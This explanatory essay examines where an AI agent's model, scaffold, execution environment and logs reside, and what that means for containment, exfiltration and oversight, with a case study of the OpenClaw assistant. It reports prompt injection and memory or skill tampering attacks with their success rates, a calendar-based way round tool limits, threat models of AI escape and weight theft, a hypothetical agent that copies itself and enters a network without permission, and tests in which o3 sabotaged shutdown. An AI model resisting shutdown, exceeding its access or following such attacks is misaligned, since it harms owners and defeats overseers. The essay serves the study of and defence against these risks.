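# Where an AI agent is located, and what that means for containment, exfiltration and oversight

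## The parts of an AI agent and three answers to where it is

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. A user gives it a task in ordinary words, such as repairing a program or summarising a folder of contracts, and the system takes many small steps before reporting back. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026), the US standards agency NIST defined an agent system as a combination of one or more generative models with "scaffolding software", which gives them tools to use. Familiar examples include coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which read and edit a programmer's files and run commands.

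The model and the scaffolding software usually run on different machines, and the agent's commands may take effect on a third. Often no single company owns all of them. The question of where an agent is therefore has more than one reasonable answer, and a person's answer tends to determine what they expect a firewall to stop, what they worry might leak, and whom they would call to shut the agent down.

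### The parts

Model weights are the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model, even without the developer's permission. Running a trained model on an input is called inference. For most commercial agents, the weights are held on an inference endpoint, meaning servers that receive text and return the model's output. The output may include a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder".

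A tool call has no effect until a program, called the scaffold, acts on it. The scaffold runs the agent's loop. It builds the prompt, calls the endpoint, passes on the model's tool calls, and repeats. Many engineers say "harness" instead, but they don't all mean the same thing. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes the harness from the environment in which the agent does its task. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code includes the execution environment in the harness. The narrower meaning works better for questions of location, because the harness and the environment can be on separate machines.

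The execution environment is the machine on which the agent's commands and code take effect. OpenAI's *Architecture*, a page of developer documentation, gives as examples a remote sandbox, a laptop, a Docker container (a packaged, partly isolated workspace) and a function on Amazon's cloud. A sandbox is an execution environment whose operator has limited which files and networks the code inside can reach. An agent that only answers questions or calls outside services may have no execution environment.

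The last part is the session log, the stored record of an agent's prompts, outputs, tool calls and results. It is easy to forget because people can picture the agent working without it, but it contains a copy of nearly everything sensitive that passed through the session. It can be kept on any of these machines or on a separate one.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a programmer types "fix the failing tests" into a coding agent on a laptop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* breaks this request into six actions: run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which describes OpenAI's rival product, has the easiest account to follow of the traffic between the laptop and the model. The two products differ in detail, but in both, the scaffold and the commands run on the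 laptop and the model runs elsewhere.

1. The laptop acts first. The programmer, or the programmer's employer, operates it. The scaffold runs under the programmer's own account, so it can open the project's files and use the terminal. It assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of what the sandbox permits, the current folder, the name of the command shell and, at the end, the request itself.

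2. The provider's endpoint acts next. The scaffold sends the prompt over the internet, and the provider's servers convert it into tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text), run the model and return a tool call: run the test suite. At this point those servers have received the request, the instructions and a folder path. In Bolin's example the path contains his user name. They have normally received none of the source code.

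3. Back on the laptop, the scaffold reads the tool call and checks whether it may go ahead. Claude Code can stop here and ask the programmer. In current versions, though, terminal sessions start in a mode where a separate classifier model reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, so a person may approve nothing by hand.

4. The laptop now serves as the execution environment. The test runner starts as an ordinary process and, unless there is a sandbox, can touch whatever the programmer's account can touch. The provider has no view of that process. It will learn only what the scaffold chooses to send.

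5. The scaffold adds the test output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the endpoint again. "Read the error output" therefore needs no command of its own. The error text is simply part of the next request.

6. The model's next outputs are a search and then a request to read particular files. The laptop does the searching and reading, and the scaffold sends the results off. This is the moment at which source code leaves the programmer's machine in quantity, and nothing has gone wrong.

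7. The endpoint returns the text of an edit. The provider's servers never touch the disk. The scaffold on the laptop saves a snapshot of the old file and writes the new one.

8. The tests run again on the laptop, the scaffold sends the result, and the endpoint returns a message with no tool call in it. That ends the turn. Claude Code has meanwhile written each message, tool use and result to a plain text file in the programmer's home directory, which is the session log.

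If the model makes one tool call per reply, this small repair takes six requests to the endpoint, and each contains everything in the one before. If every step adds about the same amount of text, the six requests carry 1 + 2 + … + 6 = 21 times that amount, and in general *n* requests carry *n*(*n* + 1)/2 times that amount. Bolin concedes that the growth is quadratic. The endpoint offers a way to refer back to an earlier response, but Codex does not use it, partly so that OpenAI can serve customers who have opted out of data retention. So a provider may receive the same file several times and still keep no copy, but a user can observe only what is sent, not whether it is kept.

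### Three pictures of where the agent is

Someone who has just installed a coding agent will probably picture a program on their laptop. Vendors' descriptions encourage this. Bolin calls Codex's command-line version a "local software agent", and Anthropic says Claude Code "runs in your terminal". Much of this picture is right, since the files change on the laptop, the commands run with the user's permissions, and pressing Escape cancels the running tool call. It also explains why the same product carries different risks in different places. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* contrasts an agent on a corporate laptop inside a company network with the same agent on a personal phone, where the stakes and the data it can access are different.

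The local picture leaves out the steady flow of text to the endpoint. It can also be wrong about where the loop runs, because the device displaying a session may not be the one running it. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* describes cloud sessions, which a user can start from the same terminal. The session keeps running after the user closes the laptop, because the loop and the commands both run on cloud machines. By default the cloud machine clones the project from GitHub, a code-hosting site, so it would test the last version the programmer uploaded, which might not include a change made five minutes ago. Anthropic also offers the reverse, called Remote Control, which lets a user view and steer a session from a phone while its code and files stay on the laptop.

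OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes an arrangement in which OpenAI runs the scaffold and the user's laptop can be the execution environment. The user starts a small program called an executor, which connects outward to OpenAI, waits for commands, runs them and returns the results. Files change and commands run on the laptop, as the local picture predicts, but OpenAI runs the program that calls the model. If the user kills the executor, the agent can no longer act on that laptop, though the session still exists at OpenAI.

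The opposite view places the agent at the endpoint. Spring 2026 course material from the University of Virginia states that "The agent is the model" and treats Claude Code as scaffolding that supplies "hands and eyes". This view is reasonable because the choice of which file to open and what to change comes from the weights, and the same scaffold may behave quite differently if a provider replaces the model. It also draws attention to the weights, but it obscures the fact that the endpoint only returns text. Whether a bad output deletes a scratch file or a customer database depends on machines the model's developer may not operate. Anthropic (2026) made this point in its March response to the NIST request, using the example of prompt injection, an attack that places hostile instructions in a web page or document the agent reads. A model that falls for the attack fails in the same way whether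 it is in a tight sandbox or has access to a store of passwords, but the consequences are very different.

The scaffold sits between the two, and engineers who build agents often mean the scaffold when they say "agent". Shortly after calling Codex a local software agent, Bolin writes of "our agent (or 'harness')". OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* calls the harness the "control plane". It runs the loop, calls the model, handles approvals and tracing, and keeps the state of the run. The scaffold is the place to start when finding out what an agent did and why, because the tool calls and their results pass through it. But treating the scaffold as the agent gives an incomplete picture. The scaffold contains none of the model's abilities, and its operator can point it at another model, as Codex users can by changing the endpoint setting. The scaffold also may not register what a command does once it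 is running. If it starts a script that starts ten more processes, it records only what comes back as output.

NIST's definition does not exactly match any of these answers. It treats the model and scaffold as one system and uses "deployment environments" to mean the "locations where the system's actions take place". On that reading, an agent can be deployed on a laptop even if neither its weights nor its scaffold is there.

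### Containment, exfiltration and oversight

Containment means limiting which systems an agent's actions can reach. Exfiltration means moving something out of a system without permission. The term is of little use unless one specifies what is being moved, which could be model weights, user data, or credentials such as passwords and access keys. Oversight is the ability to see what an agent is doing and to stop it. A company may have only the first of these abilities, for example if it keeps complete logs of an agent but has no quick way to stop it.

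Each word takes on a different meaning depending on where a person believes the agent to be.

| Where the agent is thought to be | Containment | Exfiltration | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The local process | Restricting the files, commands and networks open to a program on the user's machine | User data or credentials leaving that machine | The user watches the screen, reads the local log and kills the process |
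| The remote endpoint | Restricting what the servers that hold the weights can connect to | Model weights leaving the provider's servers | The provider inspects requests and outputs and can refuse to serve them |
| The scaffold | Restricting which tools the model can call and which calls go through | User data or credentials leaving through a tool call that the scaffold allowed | Whoever runs the scaffold reads the session log, demands approvals and halts the loop |

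Each of these cells is correct. Problems arise when two people use the same word for different rows, or when someone secures one row and assumes the others are secure too.

Suppose the programmer's employer has a rule that source code must not leave the building. A security officer with the local picture looks for odd traffic from the laptop and finds only the usual encrypted connection to the AI provider. The code left through that connection in step 6 above. Whether this counts as exfiltration depends on whose permission matters, since the programmer agreed to it by using the product but the employer may not have.

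Or suppose the provider suspends the programmer's account in the middle of a task. The agent's activity stops completely at the endpoint, which will send no more tool calls. But a test server that the agent started on the laptop twenty minutes earlier keeps running until someone finds it and stops it.

Restricting tools also leaves a gap. In Anthropic's example, an agent with access to a calendar but not email can still relay a message by editing the description of a meeting invitation, using only calls the scaffold permits. Anthropic therefore treats the scaffold as the natural place for logging and review, and the execution environment as the place for hard boundaries, which hold whatever the model outputs. It identifies egress, meaning outgoing network traffic or a permitted route for it, as the choke point for data leaving the system. That division seems right, but a boundary covers only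 what runs inside it. In Codex, for instance, the sandbox covers the product's own shell tool, but tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside services to agents, have to supply their own guardrails.

### Shlegeris's three servers and the laptop argument

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had run into these confusions in conversations about AI systems that might escape their developers' control. He addressed them in September 2024 in Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*. He wrote that when people talk about "the machine that the AI agent is running on", it is crucial to say which machine they mean, and he divided the agent among three machines.

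The inference server holds the model and generates text on request. It probably uses specialised chips, and many services inside the company share it. The scaffold server keeps the agent's context and memory, calls the inference server, interprets the reply, decides what to do with it, and handles communication with the user. The execution server runs the model's code in a sandbox and returns the results. Shlegeris held that the three servers would almost surely be logically different computers (separate to the software, even if they share hardware) and probably different physical machines.

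His case for this rests more on convenience than on caution, which makes it more persuasive. He expected the split even where everyone involved is fairly careless, because pooling many users' requests on one inference service is more efficient than giving each agent its own copy of the model, and a central scaffold service can send commands to many execution machines. A model that spends all day writing and running code will therefore mostly not touch the code that runs its own loop or the code that runs the model. The split also helps oversight, because a company can attach whatever monitoring it likes to a shared inference service, whereas someone who holds the weights directly can by default do as they please with them.

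Shlegeris applied this division to an agent on his own laptop. The agent used Anthropic's Claude, whose weights were in Anthropic's data centre, but it executed its commands on his computer. Its actions took effect on the laptop, which had no more access to the data centre than any customer has. So even if the agent "is" Claude, and Claude has its weights, it doesn't follow that the agent is close to them. The agent could try to break into the data centre over the internet, but it would have "no advantages over any other external hacker".

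The argument seems sound, but it has limits. It concerns only the agent's position, so an agent that is very good at breaking into computers is still as dangerous to the data centre as an equally skilled outsider, which may be very dangerous. It also concerns only the weights. The same agent is well placed to take the laptop owner's files and passwords, since it is already among them. Finally, the argument assumes that the execution environment is outside the developer's network. That assumption fails for an agent that does research inside an AI company, the main subject of Shlegeris's post, and one would have to work out again what each server can reach. It fails in a different way for someone who downloads a model with published weights and runs everything on one machine, though then there is no secret copy to steal.

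A model can run unsupervised inside its developer's data centre, so keeping the weights there does not guarantee oversight. People sometimes take the argument to mean that keeping the weights in place is enough for safety.

The post is now more than two years old, but its division has held up well for agents that run in the cloud, and vendors have since built it into their products. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026), from April, recommends separating the harness from the machines that run the agent's code, and advises developers to assume that attackers will attempt prompt injection and exfiltration. The separation keeps credentials away from code that a model wrote, and it prevents a crashed sandbox from ending the whole run. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), from September, describes a service in which OpenAI hosts the scaffold and the customer picks the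 execution environment. Anthropic split its hosted service, Claude Managed Agents, in a similar way. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* places the session log outside the other parts, whereas Shlegeris had left the agent's state with the scaffold server.

Agents on personal computers fit the three-server description less well. In an ordinary local session of Claude Code, the scaffold and the execution environment are on the same laptop. The same is true of OpenClaw when it runs on its user's computer with a model elsewhere. Shlegeris knew of this exception because his own agent was built that way, but he thought the arrangement would not scale. OpenAI calls it convenient for prototypes but warns that it puts the loop and the model's commands inside one boundary. Many people still use it every day, and on their computers a command that the agent runs can reach the program that is supposed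 to supervise it. The laptop argument still holds, because the weights are on another machine.

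## One conversation served by many machines

A provider usually runs a hosted model on many servers, each with its own group of chips and its own copy of the weights. A program called a load balancer sends each incoming request to a server with room for it, so one user's consecutive messages can easily go to different cities. The servers may also use different kinds of chips. InfoQ (2025) reported that Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms, and that three infrastructure bugs had made Claude's answers intermittently worse that summer.

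A single chip also works on many users' conversations at once. Unplugging one server would interrupt many conversations but probably end none of them.

### What moves from server to server

The arrangement works because the scaffold can send the whole conversation with every request, as Codex does. A server that has never handled the conversation still receives all the text it needs, though it must process that text before it can answer.

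When a model processes text, its attention layers (the parts that let earlier words influence later ones) compute two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The key works like an index entry, and the value holds the content. The server keeps both in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess all the earlier text for each new token. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, give the dimensions for Llama 3 70B, which they put at no more than a twentieth the size of frontier systems. It has 80 layers with 8 heads each, and each head stores a 128-number key and a 128-number value for every earlier token. That makes 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 163,840 numbers per token. At two bytes each, a conversation of 10,000 tokens needs a cache of about 3.3 gigabytes, while the text takes perhaps 40 kilobytes.

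Storing and moving caches of that size takes a lot of memory and bandwidth, so a new server normally gets only the text and rebuilds the cache from it. Engineers call this pre-filling. It is faster than the original generation because the server already has all the tokens and can process them in parallel. If the model is the same, the new cache matches the old one except for small rounding differences. Providers still prefer to reuse a cache when they can, and OpenAI discounts reused input by up to 95%.

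### Four candidates for what the user is talking to

If no single machine handles a whole conversation, it is unclear what the user has been talking to. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, considers four candidates. The first is the model, the abstract function that an architecture and its weights define. The second is a physical instance, a particular piece of hardware running the model for some period. The third is a virtual instance, the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware runs it. The fourth is a thread, a chain of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation's history from the one before.

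Chalmers thinks that whatever the user is talking to should actually process the user's messages and produce the replies, last as long as the conversation, and be reasonably coherent. The model doesn't meet these criteria, for three reasons that Beckmann and Butlin set out. It is an abstract object that could exist without anyone running it. It doesn't change during a conversation, whereas whatever the user is talking to apparently does. Even when it is running, it behaves so differently across contexts that no single description of its beliefs and aims would fit. The weights still matter, because a thief could use them to start any number of new conversations, although stealing them would not take anybody's existing conversation.

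He argues against identifying the interlocutor with a physical instance because of load balancing and shared hardware. If machines in New York, Texas and California handled successive messages in one conversation, the user would, on that view, have talked to three interlocutors without noticing. Each machine would also be handling conversations with many other people at the same time, possibly in quite different characters.

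The virtual instance avoids both problems, but it is harder to apply when a conversation changes models midway. This happens in ordinary use. OpenAI tells developers that routing, an A/B test or a fallback may send a request to a different model. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread. An instance belongs to the thread only while it handles one step of the conversation, so the hardware and the model can both change.

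In a chat with three turns, a standard model on server A might answer the first, a reasoning model on server B might answer the second, and the standard model might answer the third from server C. This chat involves three physical instances, two virtual instances (one for each model) and one thread.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, imagines a system that alternates between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet at every token. Congdon has not tried this but expects the output to stay coherent, and concludes that threads, if they exist at all, exist at the scale of single tokens. The definition probably still covers this case, since each step passes the history to the next. Congdon also points to mixture-of-experts models, which send different tokens through different subsets of the weights. That example is weaker because, as Beckmann and Butlin note, every token in such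 a model still goes through the same attention layers.

### Birch's objection and a reply to it

Jonathan Birch, also a philosopher, rejected all of these candidates in 2025. He argued that the steps of a conversation are linked only by the transcript and by the weights being alike, which is too little for any one entity to last through the whole exchange. He calls the impression of a continuing partner a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Birch compares the situation to a clinic where a patient sees a different doctor at each visit, and good notes help each new doctor without making them the same person as the last.

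Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch overlooks the cache. In their best example, Claude rhymed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one ending in "starving rabbit", and researchers found a representation of "rabbit" already active before the model had written any of the second line. So when Claude had written only "His hunger", the cache already held a representation of "rabbit", though the word did not yet appear in the transcript.

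Beckmann and Butlin use the same example to argue against the thread. Suppose the provider switches models just after "His hunger". Only the weights that computed the keys and values can use them, so the new model must pre-fill its own cache, and it may well produce a different ending, such as "grew into a lifelong habit". The same model on a new server would rebuild the plan to end on "rabbit". They therefore hold that a virtual instance can survive a change of machine but not a change of model, which brings in a successor.

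They also ran a small experiment on the open model Qwen 3 32B. They gave it a conversation that had drawn it away from its usual assistant character, then edited the cache by about 15% along one direction, only at the positions of the model's own earlier words, leaving the text unchanged. When asked who it was ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original cache and a "language model" every time with the edited one. They call the result preliminary, but it shows that a server can hold something that affects an agent's behaviour and would not appear in a session log. If the conversation then moved to a server that rebuilt the cache from the text, the edit would be lost.

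The reply is most convincing within a single answer. Between servers, usually only the transcript is passed on, as Birch described, and continuity depends on identical weights processing it in the same way. Beckmann and Butlin concede that one could count each server's run as a separate instance that begins by reconstructing its predecessor's history. But both sides accept that the transcript and a copy of the weights are enough to continue a conversation from anywhere, and this matters more for locating an agent than their dispute does.

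### Counting agents for the law

Courts may have to settle the question. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up the wifi, consults models from other companies, and ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist by the time the FBI calls. The article distinguishes "thin" identification, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which picks out the AI agents themselves so that a penalty can influence the one that misbehaved.

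Their test for thick identity is whether a group of AI entities pursues the same coherent set of goals, regardless of the hardware or the company that made the model. They illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. If each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, punishing only one is useless, and the law should treat the pair as one agent.

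Copies make the test hard to apply. A person can copy the weights alone, the weights with their standing instructions, or the whole conversation so far. A full copy starts with the original's goals, but the two branches then receive different messages, and neither has an obviously better claim to be the original. Arbel and colleagues describe two Claude conversations, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The two might cooperate, since both want the user to travel, or they might compete. Which they do depends largely on whether each agent just wants the user to be helped or wants to do the helping itself. Nobody can yet determine this reliably from the weights, and behaviour can be misleading.

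They propose avoiding the problem by creating a new legal entity, the "A-corp". Humans would own it and register their ownership publicly, and AI agents would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Whoever held its private cryptographic key could act for it and issue limited, revocable tokens to other agents, such as one allowing purchases of up to $100. A bank would check the token's signature and would not need to know whether the agent was the same one as yesterday. The agents in charge would have reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals, because others would waste the assets, and A-corps that chose badly would run out of money.

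This is a fairly convincing way of finding a responsible human. The prediction that A-corps would sort themselves into coherent agents is more speculative. It assumes that agents can get money and computing power only through an A-corp, but an agent with a stolen password may not need one. A valid signature shows only which credential authorised an action. If someone copied a token to an unknown machine, actions from that machine would still bind the A-corp.

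### Four ways to stop an agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The scaffold runs on the company's cloud server, the model runs at a provider's endpoint, and the agent holds a token for the company's bank account. To work faster, the agent has started three copies of itself, each running as a separate process with the conversation so far and the same token. An accountant then notices that the agents are paying a fraudulent supplier. People could respond in four ways.

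| Action | What stops | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant ends the main agent's conversation | Further turns in that conversation | The three copies, the token, payments already in the bank's queue, and the log |
| An engineer kills the main scaffold process | New prompts and tool calls from that process | The copies, the token, jobs already running on other machines, and the log if another machine stores it |
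| The bank revokes the token | New payments by any agent using that token | All four conversations and their scaffolds, and any other credentials they hold |
| The provider withdraws the model | New output from that model, for every customer | The scaffolds, logs and token, and the provider's stored copy of the weights |

Revoking the token should come first here, because the harm is money leaving the account and all four agents need the token to move it. If the main agent had issued each copy its own token, as it could in an A-corp, the bank would have to find and revoke all of them. Separate tokens are still useful for more routine incidents. Arbel and colleagues point out that when a thief takes an employee's laptop, the company can cancel that person's Slack token without locking anyone else out.

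An agent can be restarted after its scaffold is killed. A model carries nothing over from one request to the next, so a scaffold has to reconstruct any lasting identity from outside records, as Perrier and Bennett (2026) explain in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*. An engineer who restarts the program with the full log gets the agent back in the middle of its task. An incomplete restart could be worse. Perrier and Bennett distinguish what a system has in storage from what the model is given when it chooses an action. If the accountant had told the agent not to pay that supplier, and the restarted scaffold loaded the unpaid invoices but not that instruction, the payments would resume.

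Withdrawing the model affects the most people, but it may not stop this agent. If the company has set up a fallback, the next request goes to a different model with the whole transcript, the work continues, and the supplier still gets paid. The accountant would still be dealing with the same interlocutor by Chalmers's account, but with a new one that had inherited the job by Beckmann and Butlin's.

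How a model responds to being stopped may also depend on what it treats as ceasing to exist. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because some models act to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues object that if the thing with the goals is a conversation or a group of copies, the weights are the wrong thing to save. They cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt asked it to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when the prompt warned that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. Changes in wording are weak evidence for that, and the difference between "yourself" and "the machine" appeared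 only in o3 among the models tested.

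## OpenClaw: an agent on the user's computer with a model elsewhere

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people install on their own computers and talk to through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It came out in November 2025 and had more than 370,000 GitHub stars by August 2026, according to *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Owners use it to summarise email, fill in web forms, organise files and send reminders. A nonprofit foundation maintains it. OpenAI is one of the foundation's donors and employs OpenClaw's creator, but owners can connect models from many companies. The maintainers write in OpenClaw's FAQ that the code favours no lab's model.

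Of the widely used agents, OpenClaw probably comes closest to running entirely on the user's computer. By default, the loop and the commands run on the owner's machine, which also holds the memory and passwords. Usually only the model runs elsewhere.

### The Gateway and its files

OpenClaw's scaffold is the central program, called the Gateway, which runs all the time and keeps the connections to the chat apps open.

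An owner on a train might text the assistant to ask whether the plumber has sent an invoice. The message goes from the phone to the chat company's servers, and from there to the Gateway on a computer at home. The Gateway puts it into a prompt and sends the prompt to a model provider such as Anthropic. The model returns a tool call to search the owner's email. The Gateway runs the search with the owner's saved Google login and sends the results to Anthropic, where the model writes an answer. The answer returns to the phone through the Gateway and the chat company. The chat company, Anthropic and Google have each handled part of this exchange, though the owner could reasonably say that the assistant runs at home.

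The Gateway keeps two sets of files. One contains the settings, credentials and session logs. The other, the workspace, contains plain text files that shape how the model behaves. OpenClaw's documentation lists a file of operating instructions, a file for the agent's persona and boundaries (SOUL.md), a file for its name, and a profile of the owner. Another file, MEMORY.md, stores facts the agent has learned. The agent can edit these files, which is how it retains information about its owner, since the model's weights don't change between conversations.

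Owners can also install skills, which are small packages that teach the agent a task. A skill has a text description for the model to read and often a script for the computer to run.

OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* advises owners to back up the workspace so that they can later restore the assistant's "mind". The workspace is a fourth answer to where an agent is, and a fairly good one for OpenClaw. Someone who copies the workspace to a new computer and connects a model will get an assistant with the same name, manner and memories, even if the model comes from a different company.

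The agent's commands run on the Gateway's own machine unless the owner configures them to run elsewhere, and by default they don't require approval. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes this as an intentional choice for a single trusted operator. Commands start in the workspace folder, but nothing confines them to it.

### What leaves the machine

The provider receives the whole prompt at each turn. According to OpenClaw's page on context, the prompt consists of the agent's instructions, the workspace files, descriptions of the tools, the time, details of the computer, the conversation so far, the results of tool calls, and any attachments.

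| Material | Where it is stored | What the model provider receives |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, persona and owner profile | Workspace | The text, up to a size limit |
| Long-term memory | Workspace | The text, when the Gateway loads it or the agent reads it |
| Skills | Skill folders | Names, short descriptions and locations, and the full instructions if the model opens them |
| Conversation | Session log | The history, except parts the Gateway has summarised or dropped |
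| Personal files and email | The owner's disk and online accounts | Whatever the agent opens |
| Credentials | Settings folder or database | Normally nothing, unless a command prints them |

In the documentation's example, the fixed material is a system prompt of about 9,600 tokens and tool descriptions of about 8,000, so roughly 17,600 tokens go out with even a one-word greeting. The Gateway can also call the model when nobody has written to it. Ma and colleagues quote an owner who found they were paying for 48 "heartbeats" a day, which only checked whether anything was on the schedule. If each heartbeat carried the same 17,600 tokens, the provider would receive about 845,000 tokens a day from heartbeats alone.

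The chat company also stores the messages on its own servers. By default, the Gateway sends the foundation a daily update check that includes the software version and the type of computer, but no prompts or messages.

### Running the model on the same machine

An owner can replace the remote model with an open-weight one, whose developer has published the weights. The Gateway then sends its prompts to another program on the same computer. For a comfortable experience, OpenClaw's *Local models* recommends at least two top-specification Mac Studios or a comparable set of graphics cards, which costs around $30,000. A single 24-gigabyte card can handle only lighter prompts, and more slowly.

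The maintainers call local-only operation the strongest option for privacy, but the same page advises owners to keep hosted models configured as backups. If the local model crashes, the next prompt may therefore go to a cloud provider, along with the history the owner wanted to keep local. NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Way to Run an OpenClaw Agent* correctly says that keeping prompts off the cloud takes both a local model and a network rule that blocks outside model services. NVIDIA sells hardware for this and offers a product that supplies both controls, but the reasoning doesn't depend on buying either. Even with both controls, messages that arrive through WhatsApp still pass through WhatsApp's servers.

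An owner who runs the model locally loses the provider's filters, and no outside company can notice misuse or refuse the next request. Small or heavily compressed models are also easier to mislead with prompt injection, the hidden hostile instructions described earlier. When the agent and the model run on the same computer, an unsandboxed agent's commands can reach the program that serves its own model.

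### Tampering with the agent's memory

An attacker can change an assistant through the same files that let it learn. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) studied this on a working OpenClaw installation and divided the agent's persistent state into three categories. Capability consists of the installed skills, which determine what the agent can do. Identity covers the persona, the operating rules and the owner's profile, including whom the agent should trust. Knowledge is the contents of MEMORY.md, such as the owner's habits and preferences.

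The researchers installed OpenClaw on a Mac Mini and connected it to real accounts that they controlled on Gmail and Stripe, a payments service. They used Stripe's test mode so that no money moved. They chose twelve harmful outcomes. Six involved private data leaving the machine, such as a passport scan, medical notes or access keys. The other six were actions that are hard to undo, such as issuing refunds or permanently deleting email.

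For each outcome, the researchers ran a baseline with no tampering and then several versions that each altered one category of state. In nearly all the versions that altered files, the tampering happened in one session and the triggering request came in a later one, so the effect had to persist through the files. The researchers tested each model on 88 cases and averaged the results over five runs.

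An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation. The researchers checked this from outside, for example by seeing whether an email had arrived. If the agent refused, stalled or asked a question, they counted that as a successful defence.

| Successful attacks | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
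| No tampering | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Identity altered | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| Capability altered | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |
| Knowledge altered | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness is in the architecture, not in any particular model. The results mostly support this, since tampering at least doubled the success rate for every model, except that altering skills only nearly doubled it for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the choice of model still matters a lot. With the memory altered, Opus 4.6 carried out about half as many harmful actions as Sonnet 4.5.

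The results for skills are the most informative about location. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 3.3% of runs when the harmful content was in a skill's written instructions, and in every run when it was in the skill's script. The instructions are sent to the endpoint, where the model can read and reject them, but the script runs on the owner's computer and the model sees only its output. Script attacks succeeded somewhat less often against GPT-5.4, at 77.1%, because it sometimes read a script before deciding whether to run it. A model can therefore help stop these attacks, but only if the scaffold shows it the code or it is cautious enough to read the code itself.

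The defences followed the same pattern. The best one, tested only on Sonnet 4.5, was a skill that made the agent go through a checklist before acting. It cut the attack success rate to 17.5% for altered knowledge and 9.2% for altered identity, but only to 63.8% for altered skills.

Wang and colleagues also tried instructing the agent to protect its memory and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval before editing them. Across the four models, the share of malicious edits that got through fell from 87% to 5%. The share of legitimate edits that got through fell from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues see a basic trade-off between learning and safety. That may be a little too pessimistic, because an owner who is asked about a legitimate edit can approve it. Owners would then have to answer a stream of questions, however, and they do get tired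 of those.

These percentages apply when an attacker can already influence the files or get a skill installed, so they don't measure how likely an ordinary owner is to suffer an attack. The study covers one agent platform, twelve hand-designed scenarios, and four models that are no longer the newest. However, the researchers altered only one category of state at a time, and a real attacker could combine them.

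### Containment depends on the owner

The laptop argument implies that an attacker who takes over an OpenClaw agent gets no closer to a hosted model's weights than any other customer. Exfiltration here means losing the owner's files and credentials, and it can happen through channels the owner set up on purpose. For example, an email with a passport scan attached looks like any other email the assistant sends. The model provider may also receive the scan if the owner asks a question that requires the agent to open it, but this differs from exfiltration because the owner agreed to it.

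The agent's configuration determines whether it can reach the scan at all. OpenClaw's maintainers recommend deciding first who can message the agent, then where it can act, and considering the model last, because they assume someone will manage to manipulate the model. Anyone who can message the agent can use the tools the owner has given it. The maintainers accept prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it also gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox. By that standard, the owner would probably be responsible for guarding against many of the attacks in the Wang study.

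The owner has strong options for isolating the agent but must turn them on. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes a sandbox whose standard profile has no network access and cannot modify the system's files. Another option moves coding work to a temporary cloud machine, which holds no lasting passwords, receives credentials that expire after ten minutes, and reaches the model only through the Gateway. This gives the owner roughly the three-machine layout that Shlegeris described. Without such measures, the agent often runs on a computer that also holds personal files. NVIDIA strongly recommends running it on a dedicated or isolated machine with only the data it needs.

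Ma and colleagues studied how owners handle these choices. They collected about 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from January 31 to April 26, 2026 that mentioned OpenClaw or one of its earlier names. A language model selected the first-person accounts, and GPT-5 mini then labelled each with the human value at stake, the part of the agent involved, and whether the experience had met that value. The main analysis covers 73,093 posts.

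Values concerning what the agent could access, such as privacy and security, were satisfied in 44.4% of the relevant posts, compared with 77.3% for values concerning what it could do independently. People who wrote about risk mostly described access they had granted, and few described damage. One was afraid to connect the agent to company data. Another wrote that OpenClaw's default settings left its control panel open to anyone who found the computer's internet address. According to the current documentation, the Gateway by default accepts connections only from its own machine, so either the default has changed or the writer was mistaken.

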